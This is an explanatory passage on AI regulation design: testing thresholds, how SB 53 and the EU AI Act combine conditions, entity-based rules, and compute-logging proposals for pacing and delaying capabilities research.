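The low threshold catches about two more dangerous models than the high one but requires 172 more tests. Adding a second route into testing to the high threshold catches about one more and requires only 12 more tests. It would also cover models like Anthropic's, which can be highly capable without using much compute. No first-stage rule can raise the number caught above 16, because the test misses a fifth of dangerous models.

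How a law combines its conditions matters as much as the thresholds it sets. SB 53 reserves its fullest duties for companies that pass both a compute and a revenue threshold. This spares small firms, but it also lets a company avoid those duties by staying under either threshold. The AI Act lets the Commission bring a model under its rules by either of two routes, which makes gaps less likely and gives officials more discretion.

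A rule can also apply to companies instead of models. Dean Ball and Ketan Ramakrishnan proposed in 2025 that duties should depend on features of the developer, such as its spending on AI research. A company then couldn't avoid oversight by keeping each model just below a compute threshold, and the rules would cover models it never releases. However, they might miss a small company with one dangerous model, so a regulator would still want some way to regulate individual models.

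*Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Dean and Larsen, 2026) uses inputs at both stages. Companies would log all their computing work and limit the share that goes to improving capabilities. In the paper's example, that share falls from 66% to 20%, and 51% goes to serving customers. This avoids the need to establish what a model can do, but someone has to decide which research counts as improving capabilities, and companies would have reason to relabel that research. Dean and Larsen accept that their basic method is not robust enough to verify a slowdown, and argue that stronger auditing could limit the error to about 6%.

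The same logs could verify a delay between building a model and using it for research. Anthropic has adopted such a delay as an experiment and will wait 14 days before using each new frontier model for capabilities research. Many dangerous-capability tests take longer than that, so a company that wanted results before using a new model to help develop its successor would have to start testing during training or wait longer.
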